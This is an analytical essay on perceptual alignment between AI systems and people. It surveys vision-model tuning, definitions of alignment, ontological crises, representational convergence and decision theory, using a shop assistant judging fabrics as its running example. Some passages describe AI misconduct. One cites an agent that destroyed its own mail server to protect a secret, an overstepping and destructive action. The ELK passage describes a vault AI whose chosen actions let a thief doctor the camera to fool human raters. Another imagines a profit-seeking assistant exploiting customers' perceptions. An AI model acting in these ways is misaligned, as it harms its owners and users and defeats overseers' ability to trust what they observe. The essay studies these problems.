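Judgements about appearance can improve some abilities and weaken others. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, used a collection called NIGHTS, in which people saw a reference picture and chose which of two variations looked more like it. The pictures in each set showed roughly the same things but differed in features such as pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The researchers tuned several vision models on these choices and compared them with the originals:

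| Task | Comparisons in which tuning helped |
|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Finding a garment in a shop's catalogue from a customer's photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Dividing a picture into its parts | 16 of 20 |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |

Some of these gains were large. In the garment task, a combination of three models ranked a correct match first 23.4% of the time after tuning, up from 13.5%. But the tuned models got worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning can hurt classification when pictures that look alike belong to different categories, such as two similar bird species.

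They also tested whether any extra training would have had the same effect. They tuned models on equal numbers of examples from three other collections, then measured performance on counting and garment search. Judgements about small distortions such as blur and examples based on category labels both made little difference. The THINGS judgements, which DeepMind also used for its teacher, made performance worse.

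This doesn't contradict DeepMind's results. Sundaram and colleagues tuned models directly on THINGS, whereas DeepMind used it to build a teacher model that generated far more varied examples. The two teams also tested different abilities. Still, the comparison shows that training on judgements of one kind of similarity can do little to correct another kind of mismatch. A shop that wants its assistant to understand fabrics probably needs people to judge how fabrics feel.

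The type of match can also affect how easily people understand a model. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to say what features inside six vision models represented and to predict where in a picture a feature would respond. Features were easier to interpret in models that shared people's broad categories. Agreement on finer perceptual details was not associated with interpretability, though six models are too few to be conclusive.

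NIGHTS contains only examples on which people agreed unanimously. This makes the training signal clearer but leaves out the disagreements a model would need to learn about to serve people whose perceptions differ.

### A gap between vision and language

An assistant may recognise something in a picture and still fail to talk about it. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* using LLaVA, which connects a vision model to a language model. They removed a few concepts, including pizzas and umbrellas, from the paired pictures and text used to connect the two. The vision model could already classify these objects, and the language model had already learned the words for them.

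The combined system mentioned the missing concepts in only 21.5% of pictures that contained them, compared with 87.3% when trained on the full data. Examples of the missing concepts were enough to teach the system to link what the vision model recognised to the right word, which training on instructions about other things had not been enough to do.

The experiment shows that an AI system can have the relevant information and still need specific training to use it. A shop's AI assistant, for example, might have a component that recognises coarse wool but be unable to answer a customer who asks for something smooth. However, the mismatch in the experiment is between two parts of one system, so it doesn't test whether AI and people agree.

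Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision models. Versions whose vision and language representations matched more closely tended to do better on four tests that vision-language models often fail. But the researchers have not yet shown that correcting the mismatch would prevent those failures.

### Is this just human feedback?

A sceptic could say that perceptual data are only another form of human feedback. In both preference training and perceptual tuning, people choose between options and developers adjust a model to predict or satisfy their choices. Even the mathematics can be similar. A common way to model preferences gives each response a score, r, and calculates:

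P(A preferred to B) = exp(r<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(r<sub>A</sub>) + exp(r<sub>B</sub>)]

This has the same form as DeepMind's formula, with two options instead of three. Sundaram and colleagues also compare their approach to the use of human feedback in language models. The sceptic is right that perceptual tuning doesn't need a fundamentally different procedure.

But the two kinds of feedback can provide different information. Suppose a customer chooses a £40 cotton sweater over a £60 wool one. One assistant concludes that she finds the wool itchy, and another that she finds it expensive. Both conclusions explain her choice equally well. If the wool sweater is then reduced to £40, the first assistant will still recommend cotton, while the second may recommend wool. Her choices at different prices could eventually show which assistant is right, but asking her how the wool feels would be quicker.

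The experiment with different image collections supports the same point. All the collections had a similar format and the same number of examples, but only NIGHTS produced large improvements in counting and garment search. The results therefore depend on what people judge, even when the training procedure stays the same. Aligning perception may therefore require asking people questions specifically about perception, but not a separate training algorithm. How much those questions are needed depends on what a model can learn from ordinary preferences.

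### An experiment with fabrics

Researchers could turn the shop's comparison of customers' choices with wearers' ratings into a direct test, again allowing the same amount of people's time for each. They could start with a single base model and ask people to handle 60 fabrics. They would use 40 for training and keep 20 for the final test, then make five copies of the model:

| Copy | Further training |
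|---|---|
| Base | None |
| General | Ordinary instruction and preference training, with nothing about fabrics |
| Choices | People's choices between garments made from the 40 fabrics |
| Ratings | People's ratings of how the 40 fabrics feel |
| Shuffled | The same ratings, assigned to the wrong fabrics |

The shuffled copy would show how much of any improvement came from practice with the format and vocabulary of the ratings. Removing the instructions served a similar purpose in the brain study.

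All five copies would then judge the 20 new fabrics from the same descriptions. Researchers should measure how well each copy predicts the average rating and how well it predicts differences between people, since tuning may improve one and harm the other. The analysis could follow *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), which compares base and fine-tuned models with human ratings on each of 11 sensory and motor dimensions and on their overall structure. With fabrics, this could show whether a copy had improved on softness but not on warmth.

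The test would also need roughly 290 independent judgements from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 30% to 20%. Twenty fabrics can provide that many judgements if the copies rate each one on several qualities or compare them in pairs. But judgements about the same fabric aren't fully independent, so it would be safer to keep back more fabrics.

If only the ratings copy improved on the new fabrics, that would be strong evidence that perception needs its own data. If the choices copy did equally well, preference training would be enough, provided it covered the right products. If the choices copy did so only after people had spent ten times as long providing choices, ratings would be a faster remedy but not the only one. If the general copy also did equally well, the shop wouldn't need to collect any data about fabrics.

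## The objection that perception is a matter of capability

Even if wearers' ratings taught an assistant something that customers' choices could not, a critic could say that it had only learned more about wool. Few people would call an AI system's ignorance of tide tables an alignment problem. On this view, alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, and an assistant that misjudges how a sweater feels may still be trying to do the right thing. If it is capable and trying to help, it will get the missing knowledge by asking wearers, observing them or experimenting. Developers who built capable systems with good aims would then get good judgements about itchiness without working on them separately.

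### Trying to do what someone wants

The critic's idea of alignment follows a well-known definition. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose an assistant thinks H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants and is only wrong about what that is. He calls this the *de dicto* reading, on which the assistant's aim is "whatever H wants". On the *de re* reading, the assistant would have to aim at the particular thing H wants, so it would be misaligned if it set out to buy apples.

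By Christiano's definition, an assistant that suggests an itchy sweater while trying to make the wearer comfortable is aligned. He says that learning more about her would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Jha and colleagues describe a broader usage, in which an aligned AI reliably does what people want. Under that usage, the suggestion is a failure of alignment, and learning more about the wearer would make the assistant more aligned.

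Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the broad one includes many problems that he considers much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. The point about techniques counts against the critic, because if misjudging wool needs different techniques from having a bad aim, it is a separate problem at least in the sense that it needs its own remedy. The narrow definition puts the problem outside alignment without solving it, so the critic still has to rely on capable systems correcting their own misjudgements.

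The narrow definition is also hard to apply. Christiano calls it "extremely imprecise" and says it is unclear what counts as an AI system's motive. A developer can't simply infer the motive from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but that isn't what most people are trying to achieve. So she needs some evidence of what the assistant was aiming for before she can attribute a bad suggestion to ignorance.

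The label can affect how the shop handles an error. Suppose the shop has an alignment team that looks for bad aims and a product team that looks for bad suggestions. If the itchy sweater counts as misalignment, the alignment team will test for it, and a rule against releasing misaligned systems could delay the launch. If it counts as missing knowledge, the product team will probably list it as an improvement for the next version. Both teams might miss an error that causes few returns.

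Estimates of risk also depend on the label. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano says his 10% figure covers only part of the risk from AI, roughly the case in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and it isn't even trying to. A disaster caused by a system that was trying to do what people want but misjudged what they can bear would presumably fall outside the 10%.

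But a safety rule can cover a fault without calling it an alignment problem. Cruise recalled 950 cars over a mainly perceptual failure, and nobody had to decide first whether the cars were misaligned. It seems more sensible to decide who tests for a fault, and whether it can stop a release, based on the harm it is likely to cause.

### Knowing without caring

The critic can add that perceptual knowledge doesn't make a system safe. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano describes the stereotypical bad case as a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips. Such a system could know precisely how hunger and cold feel to people and still have no reason to prevent either.

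Perceptual knowledge can even make a bad goal more dangerous. An AI sales assistant designed only to maximize profit could learn which sweaters feel soft in the fitting room but itch by the afternoon, then recommend those. A fraudster's voice-cloning system works better if it can tell which voices sound trustworthy.

This is a good reason not to treat perceptual alignment as enough for safety. But if a system judged every fabric as people do and still had a bad goal, that would be evidence that the two problems are separate.

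A developer who could fix only an assistant's goals or its perception would usually do better to fix the goals. A well-meaning assistant with poor perception would probably accept correction, while a hostile one could use better perception against its users.

### Asking, observing and experimenting

Christiano expects an aligned AI to work out when to ask the person a question. It should weigh how important the decision is to them, how confident it is in its own guess and how annoying the question would be. He adds that it can get this wrong as well.

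Perceptual errors make that mistake more likely. Suppose that buying an itchy sweater causes the wearer 10 units of annoyance and answering a question causes her 1. The assistant should then ask whenever the chance of an itch is above 10%. If the true chance is 40%, the expected annoyance from not asking is 4. But an assistant that has misjudged the wool might put the chance at 2% and the expected annoyance at 0.2, so it won't ask. A more capable assistant could allow for this by tracking how often its confident guesses are wrong, or by taking into account that it can't feel fabric. The critic's argument therefore requires a system that can account for the limits of its own perception as well as learn.

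Some errors are hard to notice because both sides use the same words. Suppose the wearer calls a fabric soft if it feels gentle on her skin, and the assistant calls it soft if it bends easily. They will agree about silk, sacking and most things in between. Then she asks for a soft sweater and gets a loose mohair knit that drapes well but scratches. She may blame the manufacturer, since neither of them has an obvious reason to ask what the other means by "soft". In other cases, the person affected can't explain the problem. If a scratchy vest makes a baby cry, the cause may go unnoticed because babies cry for many reasons.

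In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI that learns by observing them has to predict the rest from a limited sample. For example, if someone has never owned a cashmere sweater, her purchases can't show how she would feel about one.

Experiments can reveal more about what people feel, but a person has to undergo them. That is acceptable when the risk is an itchy sweater, but less acceptable when it is a medicine's side effects or an alarm that is too loud. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that was keeping a secret for someone other than its owner. To protect the secret, it destroyed its own mail server, without realising that its owner would lose access too. This mistake concerned computers rather than how anything feels, and a more capable agent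 might well have avoided it. Still, the agent could have asked the other person to change a password, which would have been harmless, and anything it learned from the mistake came too late to save the server.

Perhaps capable systems won't need to ask, because they will come to perceive things as people do. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found the reverse for one kind of perception. The researchers tested models from a large collection of vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network, on 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They measured how far each distortion moved a model's internal representation of the photograph, then correlated those distances with ratings people had already given the distorted versions.

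Across the collection, models that classified pictures more accurately matched people less well. Larger models also matched people less well, as did models trained more times on the same images and models trained with techniques that usually improve performance on new pictures. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference.

One possible explanation for this result is that training on classification rewards a model for ignoring noise that doesn't change what a picture shows, whereas a person can recognise a cat in a photograph and also see that the photograph is grainy. The result may not apply to other kinds of perception, and in the 45-model study the more accurate models made slightly more human-like errors. The models in the collection were also image classifiers, not assistants that could talk to people. Together the two studies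 suggest that getting better at a task can move a model towards human perception or away from it, depending on what the task rewards.

The critic can reasonably answer that an assistant can model human perception without sharing it. A system that ignores grain when it identifies cats could learn separately that people dislike grainy photographs. The critic's prediction is therefore plausible where people can describe a quality and mistakes are obvious and do little harm. It is much less plausible where people and the assistant unknowingly use the same words for different perceptions, or where the first mistake does serious harm.

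### When a goal loses its terms

So far the assistant's aim has been fixed and only its knowledge has been in doubt. But the assistant has to represent the aim "make her comfortable" somehow, and it can do so only with the concepts it has.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when those terms change. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which the agent understands as a fact about moving atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, and its new ontology may have no atoms in it as basic objects. It understands the world better than before, but its old goal no longer says which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

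His worked example is a corridor. An agent thinks the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between them. Then it learns that there are five positions. De Blanc translates the goal by giving each new position a probability of corresponding to each old one:

value of new position = Σ (probability that it corresponds to an old position × value of that old position)

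He chose the probabilities by computer search. The program looked for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as closely as possible, what the other would predict about the agent's movements and about what it would see. The best result from ten runs was this:

| New position | Corresponding old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
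| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The table gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other position 0, as it should. It handles other goals less well. If the programmer had wanted the agent to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same table would give position 4 a value of 1 and position 3 a value of about 0.5. Nothing in either model shows whether the programmer wanted position 3, the middle, to be worth about half as much as position 4.

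An ontological crisis is a problem for the critic because more knowledge causes it, but it is less clear that it has anything to do with perception. De Blanc assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, and his method relies on this assumption to compare the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. He leaves to others the case where the sensors are replaced, which is the most like the sweater example because the assistant receives text instead of sensations from the wearer's skin.

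De Blanc also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's percepts, which would avoid the crisis because the set of possible percepts doesn't change. He finds this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about what happens in the world, and an agent that aimed only for certain sensor readings might tamper with their source.

### What people's values point to

The same difficulty arises between a person and an AI, even if neither changes its mind. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe. Our eyes receive light, but we care about trees and other people. We also care whether people we will never meet are happy, and some people care whether ghosts are happy.

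An AI trying to help someone may predict badly if it adopts her model of the world, because her model is partly wrong. But if it uses its own model, the things she cares about may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the latent variables in her model correspond to in the world or in another model.

Asking people doesn't solve this by itself. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low rankings to worlds where news reports show mass graves, but they miss killings that never reach the news. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported, even though both its questions and their answers were sincere.

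A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* concludes that alignment includes learning people's prior beliefs, or at least those they would endorse on reflection, as much as their values. If an AI believed the moon was made of blue cheese and the person it served didn't trust that belief, she might reject its plans even if it had her goals exactly right. On this view, Christiano's distinction between motive and knowledge wrongly excludes part of alignment.

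Wentworth's examples are mainly about concepts, since he says human values concern inferred things and not sense data. But *the pointers problem distilled*, a shorter account by another writer, includes someone's inner experience of happiness among the things that values depend on and nobody else can directly observe. Similarly, the wearer of a sweater feels an itch, but for the assistant the itch is a latent variable that it has to infer from complaints and returns.

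Wentworth is hopeful about concepts such as "tree", because trees are a pattern that even an alien would find useful for prediction. "Itchy" is a less obvious pattern, because it depends on how fabrics affect people. An alien that studied only cloth might never need the concept, but it probably would if it had to predict what people would wear. Itchiness is also easier to ask about than the happiness of distant strangers, because the wearer can usually tell whether she itches.

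### The diamond in the vault

Three years after he published his narrow definition, Christiano co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes a problem about matching an AI's model of the world to a person's as central to aligning powerful systems.

In their example, an AI called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, developers train the system to predict those judgements, and it carries out the sequence it predicts people would rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might protect the diamond, while another might let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of the diamond.

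The system's predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera would show. But that knowledge has no effect on which actions the system chooses, because the choice depends only on how the video looks. The developers therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can check its answers only in cases that people understand, and two different reporters would pass:

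| What happens | Direct translator says | Human simulator says |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and doctors the camera | It is gone | It is there |

The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps a record of what is at every point in space, the translator searches that record for the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe. Both give the same answers in the easy cases used for training, unless people make mistakes in those cases. If they do, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

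The human simulator has excellent perceptual alignment by Zhong and colleagues' definition, because its assessments agree with people's. It is also the reporter that lets the thief escape. Whether the diamond is there doesn't depend on how things look to anyone, so the vault is a case about facts and concepts, and closer agreement with human perception would not help.

For itchiness, the shop wants a form of human simulation, but the assistant has to simulate the right moment. An assistant trained on what customers say when they look at catalogue photographs could learn to predict whether a sweater will look soft to them, but the shop needs it to predict how the sweater will feel to them after a day's wear. As with the two reporters, both predictions might fit every example until there is a sweater that looks soft but scratches.

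Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubt that an AI will differ from people as cleanly as quantum physics differs from classical physics. They worry more about messy differences, in which some of a model's thinking has no short explanation. It would then be hard to tell whether the model's words described its own beliefs or only predicted what a person would say. They were unsure whether matching the AI's model of the world to a person's made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, although most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered.

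These arguments weaken the claim that every perceptual error is just missing knowledge. One way to distinguish missing knowledge from a goal that isn't tied to human experience is to see how the assistant responds when the wearer says a recommended sweater itches. If it treats her complaint as evidence that it misjudged the sweater's comfort, its goal is tied to her experience, and Christiano could fairly call the error ignorance. If the assistant's concept of "comfort" is just a formula for fibre width, her complaint has no bearing on whether it succeeded, and more knowledge would make it better at finding narrow fibres.

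### Will capable systems converge?

The critic can also argue that the mismatch might shrink as systems improve, if capable systems all end up representing the world in much the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar. On this account, images and text are two views of one world, and a model that learns enough from either will arrive at a similar representation.

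The hypothesis would help the critic only if people's representations are the same as, or close to, the one that models converge on. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the prediction that if brains share this representation of reality, larger and more competent models should match brain activity more closely. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the theory behind the hypothesis also assumes each sensor gives a different reading for each event. A catalogue that describes both soft and coarse sweaters as "100% wool" doesn't meet that condition.

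Much of the evidence comes from a test with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, researchers find the 10 most similar pictures according to a vision model and the 10 most similar captions according to a language model:

score = number of items on both lists / 10

Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got 0.135, so the lists shared between one and two items on average. When they drew the lists from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections that large.

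Agreement is harder in a larger collection because there are more close matches to choose from. In a shop with 1,000 garments, the closest matches for a grey wool sweater may be the other sweaters, and two different systems can agree on those. With 15 million garments, each system can find hundreds of grey wool sweaters, and the two must agree on which of these are closest to the first. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed stable when they lengthened the lists of closest matches in proportion to the collection. The models therefore agreed on broad categories but not on the details.

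They also tested 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models did not continue the earlier trend, and their agreement with vision models levelled off. The trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to predicting text. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the text was only part of the cause.

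One of their measures gave a less discouraging result. When they compared how models ordered pictures within a single category, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% as high as agreement between vision models. The two kinds of model evidently share some finer structure, even if they rarely choose the same nearest neighbours.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different weakness in the evidence. Some similarity scores rise just because a model has longer lists of numbers or more layers to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recorded the scores that arose by chance:

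corrected score = (observed score − chance threshold) / (1 − chance threshold)

The chance threshold is a score that shuffled pairs exceed only 5% of the time. Scores below it count as 0 and scores above it are rescaled, so with a threshold of 0.30, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that with only 1,024 items, even the neighbours reflect broad categories.

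Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.864 for language models with random, untrained weights, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. That comparison uses the kind of overall measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, so the exact figures may mean little. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every resemblance between models reveals something about the world.

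Convergence may also depend on what developers train models to do. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which tests of similarity independently trained models reliably pass. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure behind their own observations. That reading gives no particular reason to expect a model trained without data about touch to converge on how wool feels.

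The title of *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) is more encouraging, and it concerns the comparison that matters here, between models and people. Koepke's and Gröger's teams compared models with one another, using pictures, text and video, and Koepke's team also used sound. Neither team tested touch, but the shop needs an assistant that can tell which of two wool sweaters a customer will find itchy.

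## The objection that perception and goals cannot be pulled apart

Treating a misjudgement of wool as missing knowledge assumes that an assistant's knowledge is separate from its goals. The shop's test for locating a fault rests on the same assumption, because it corrects knowledge and goals one at a time. Arguments from economics, psychology and moral philosophy suggest that the two may be harder to separate than this.

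### The shopper and the detective

The usual argument for separating perception from goals starts from a story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list and the detective's record both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct his mistake by changing the word in his record, but changing the list wouldn't correct the shopper's mistake, because he bought the wrong thing.

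Philosophers say that the list and the record have different directions of fit. Anscombe never used that phrase, but John Searle, who used the idea extensively, considered her story its best illustration. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, a belief is true if the world is as the person believes, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants. An assistant's judgement that a sweater is soft is like the detective's record, so the assistant should revise it if the wearer starts scratching. The goal of keeping her comfortable is like the shopping list, so the assistant should keep that goal and change its suggestion.

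Direction of fit is harder to use as a full definition of belief and desire, and Sobel and Copp argue against this use. People sometimes keep a belief despite the evidence against it, or stop wanting something once they learn they can't have it. But separating perception from goals requires only that there be different standards for getting each one right, and the story shows that there are.

### One choice, two explanations

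Suppose an itch would cause the wearer 5 units of annoyance, and a certain sweater has a 40% chance of making her itch, so the expected annoyance is 2. One assistant wrongly thinks the chance is 80%. Another has the chance right but counts an itch as 10 units of annoyance. Both calculate an expected annoyance of 4 and reject the sweater, although the first has misjudged the sweater and the second has the wrong goal.

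Offering the assistants more choices doesn't necessarily help. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a general recipe for producing such pairs. If one assistant gives an outcome the probability p and the value u, another that gives it the probability q will make the same choices as long as its value for that outcome is:

u′ = u × p / q

For the itch, this gives −5 × 0.8 / 0.4 = −10. If the first assistant values a sweater that doesn't itch at 6, the second must value it at 6 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 2. Both then value the uncertain sweater at −2.8. They will also agree about any refund or discount that depends on whether the sweater itches, if their values for those differ by the same factors.

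Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because how much something is worth to a person can depend on how the world turns out. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, illustrates it with a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. Extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered. Suppose it would be worth twice as much, and she thinks he has a 50% chance of recovering. She would then be indifferent between a bet that pays £1 if he recovers and one that pays £2 if he doesn't. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she put his chances at two in three.

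In Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, a person's bets reveal a single set of probabilities only if one assumes that utilities don't depend on the state of the world, and the bets can't confirm that assumption. Savage admitted in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was willing to live with it until something better came along.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a broader result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's biases and false beliefs, so misjudging wool would belong there. They show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour will fit the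 observations whatever reward it is paired with.

Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. An AI system that inferred someone's reward this way and acted on it couldn't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

One might hope to choose the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But some absurd explanations are very simple. Here are four for an assistant that always suggests the scratchiest sweater in the shop:

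| Goal | How the assistant turns the goal into suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | It suggests the scratchiest sweater whatever its goal |
| To suggest the scratchiest sweater | It does what its goal rewards most |
| Not to suggest the scratchiest sweater | It does what its goal rewards least |
| To make the wearer comfortable | It mistakes scratchy wool for soft wool |

The first three explanations can be constructed for any behaviour, and they add almost nothing to the length of a program that describes it. The sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the assistant wants the wearer to be uncomfortable but its planner does the opposite of what would achieve that goal. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the assistant is clumsily trying to help the wearer or clumsily trying to make them uncomfortable.

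Two parts of the argument are less secure than the proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main reason is that the sensible explanation would have to include the exact size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational.

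These results limit what an observer can learn from behaviour, but they don't show that perception and goals are the same thing. Someone who knows only that a rectangle has an area of 12 can't tell whether it is 3 by 4 or 2 by 6, but its length and width are still separate quantities.

The comparison assumes that beliefs and desires exist apart from the choices they explain. Tsakas makes this assumption openly, and notes that others treat beliefs as parameters in a model of someone's choices. If beliefs are only parameters, asking which of the two assistants misjudged the wool makes no sense. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* takes the opposite view, that two descriptions can lead to the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. This seems right for the assistants, since they would react differently to learning that the sweater was certain to itch.

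### Evidence that separates them

One way to test for that difference is to have the shop tell both assistants that a sweater will definitely itch, and also offer a thin cotton one that will leave the wearer cold, which both count as a harm of 7. The assistant that counts an itch as 5 will choose the itchy sweater, while the one that counts it as 10 will choose the cotton. The test works only if the assistants believe the shop, and if being told about the itch doesn't change how much it matters to them. Rane and colleagues also relied on an assumption when they inferred a person's construal and reward together, since they gave the observer only two possible construals.

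Tsakas found a way to measure a person's belief without first knowing how much they care about the outcome. Suppose the paralysed man takes part in a drug trial. He has a 50% chance of receiving the drug, and nobody tells his wife whether he got it. An experimenter offers her some bets on whether he got the drug that pay only if he recovers, and others that pay only if he doesn't. Within each set of bets, a pound is worth the same to her whether or not he got the drug, so her choices show how likely she thinks it is that he got it in each case.

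Suppose the bets show that she would think it 60% likely that he had received the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he didn't. If r is her overall probability of recovery, then:

0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

So r is 50%, and we can then calculate that she gives him a 40% chance without the drug. This is what she would have believed if there had been no trial. The method works only if she thinks the drug affects his chances and cares whether he took it only because of that effect. Lasting side effects would break the second condition. Tsakas claims only to have replaced an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. The shop could try something similar by adding softener to a random half of its sweaters, then offering the assistant bets on which ones it had treated.

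The shop could also ask the assistant how likely an itch is and how bad it would be. Many economists have refused to use such answers because they want to infer beliefs from choices alone. In a separate paper on whether bets reveal beliefs, Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem needs preferences that go beyond choices. The shop has no reason to avoid such answers, but it needs them to come from the same judgements that produce the assistant's suggestions. A language model might instead give whatever answer people tend to like.

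Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, so looking inside the assistant provides a new kind of evidence. Researchers have found something like a colour wheel in the layers of small language models, and they might find an estimate of itchiness in the same way. To check whether the assistant uses this estimate, they could raise it artificially and see if the assistant stops suggesting the sweater.

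Even that could mislead them, because strengthening the assistant's aversion to itching would have the same effect. They could distinguish the two changes by asking for the scratchiest sweater in the shop, for a costume. Raising the assistant's estimate of how scratchy one sweater is should make it more likely to suggest that sweater, while strengthening its aversion should not. This assumes that the assistant uses the same estimate for both requests.

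The problem of inferring goals from behaviour therefore makes it harder to show that perception has failed independently and to choose a remedy. People face the same problem when they judge one another's mistakes, yet they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Developers would have to give an AI observer similar assumptions.

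### What people notice when they plan

A second challenge is that goals affect perception itself. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied how people choose a construal, or simplified picture, to plan with. They proposed that people balance how useful a construal is against how much it contains:

value of a construal = value of the plan it leads to − number of details it includes

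The plan's value depends on how well it works in the real situation, including anything the construal left out. Suppose someone is crossing a living room and would take four extra steps if she overlooked the sofa. If each step and each detail in her construal subtracts 1 from the total value, including the sofa gains her 3. A lamp in the far corner isn't worth including unless she is on her way to switch it on.

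In the first experiment, 161 people steered a dot to a goal through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, all in plain view. They then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings were generally higher for obstacles that were worth including according to the formula.

People may not be good at reporting their own awareness, so 78 others took a memory test. After each maze, they saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in it. Some obstacles in these mazes were far from the best route but important for choosing it. For example, an obstacle might block a route that would otherwise be shorter. The formula predicted both how accurately people remembered the obstacles and how confident they were.

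Two control groups helped rule out simpler explanations. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but did an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along routes earlier participants had taken, so they made the same moves without planning them. After the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered, the formula still helped explain what the planners remembered.

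In another version of the experiment, the obstacles were hidden and participants uncovered them with the mouse while planning. They were more likely to uncover obstacles that scored higher on the formula, and spent longer on them. Ho and colleagues also compared a refined version of the formula with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. They combined all the predictors in one model, then removed each in turn. On each of the nine measures, removing the formula's predictions worsened the model's fit the most or second most.

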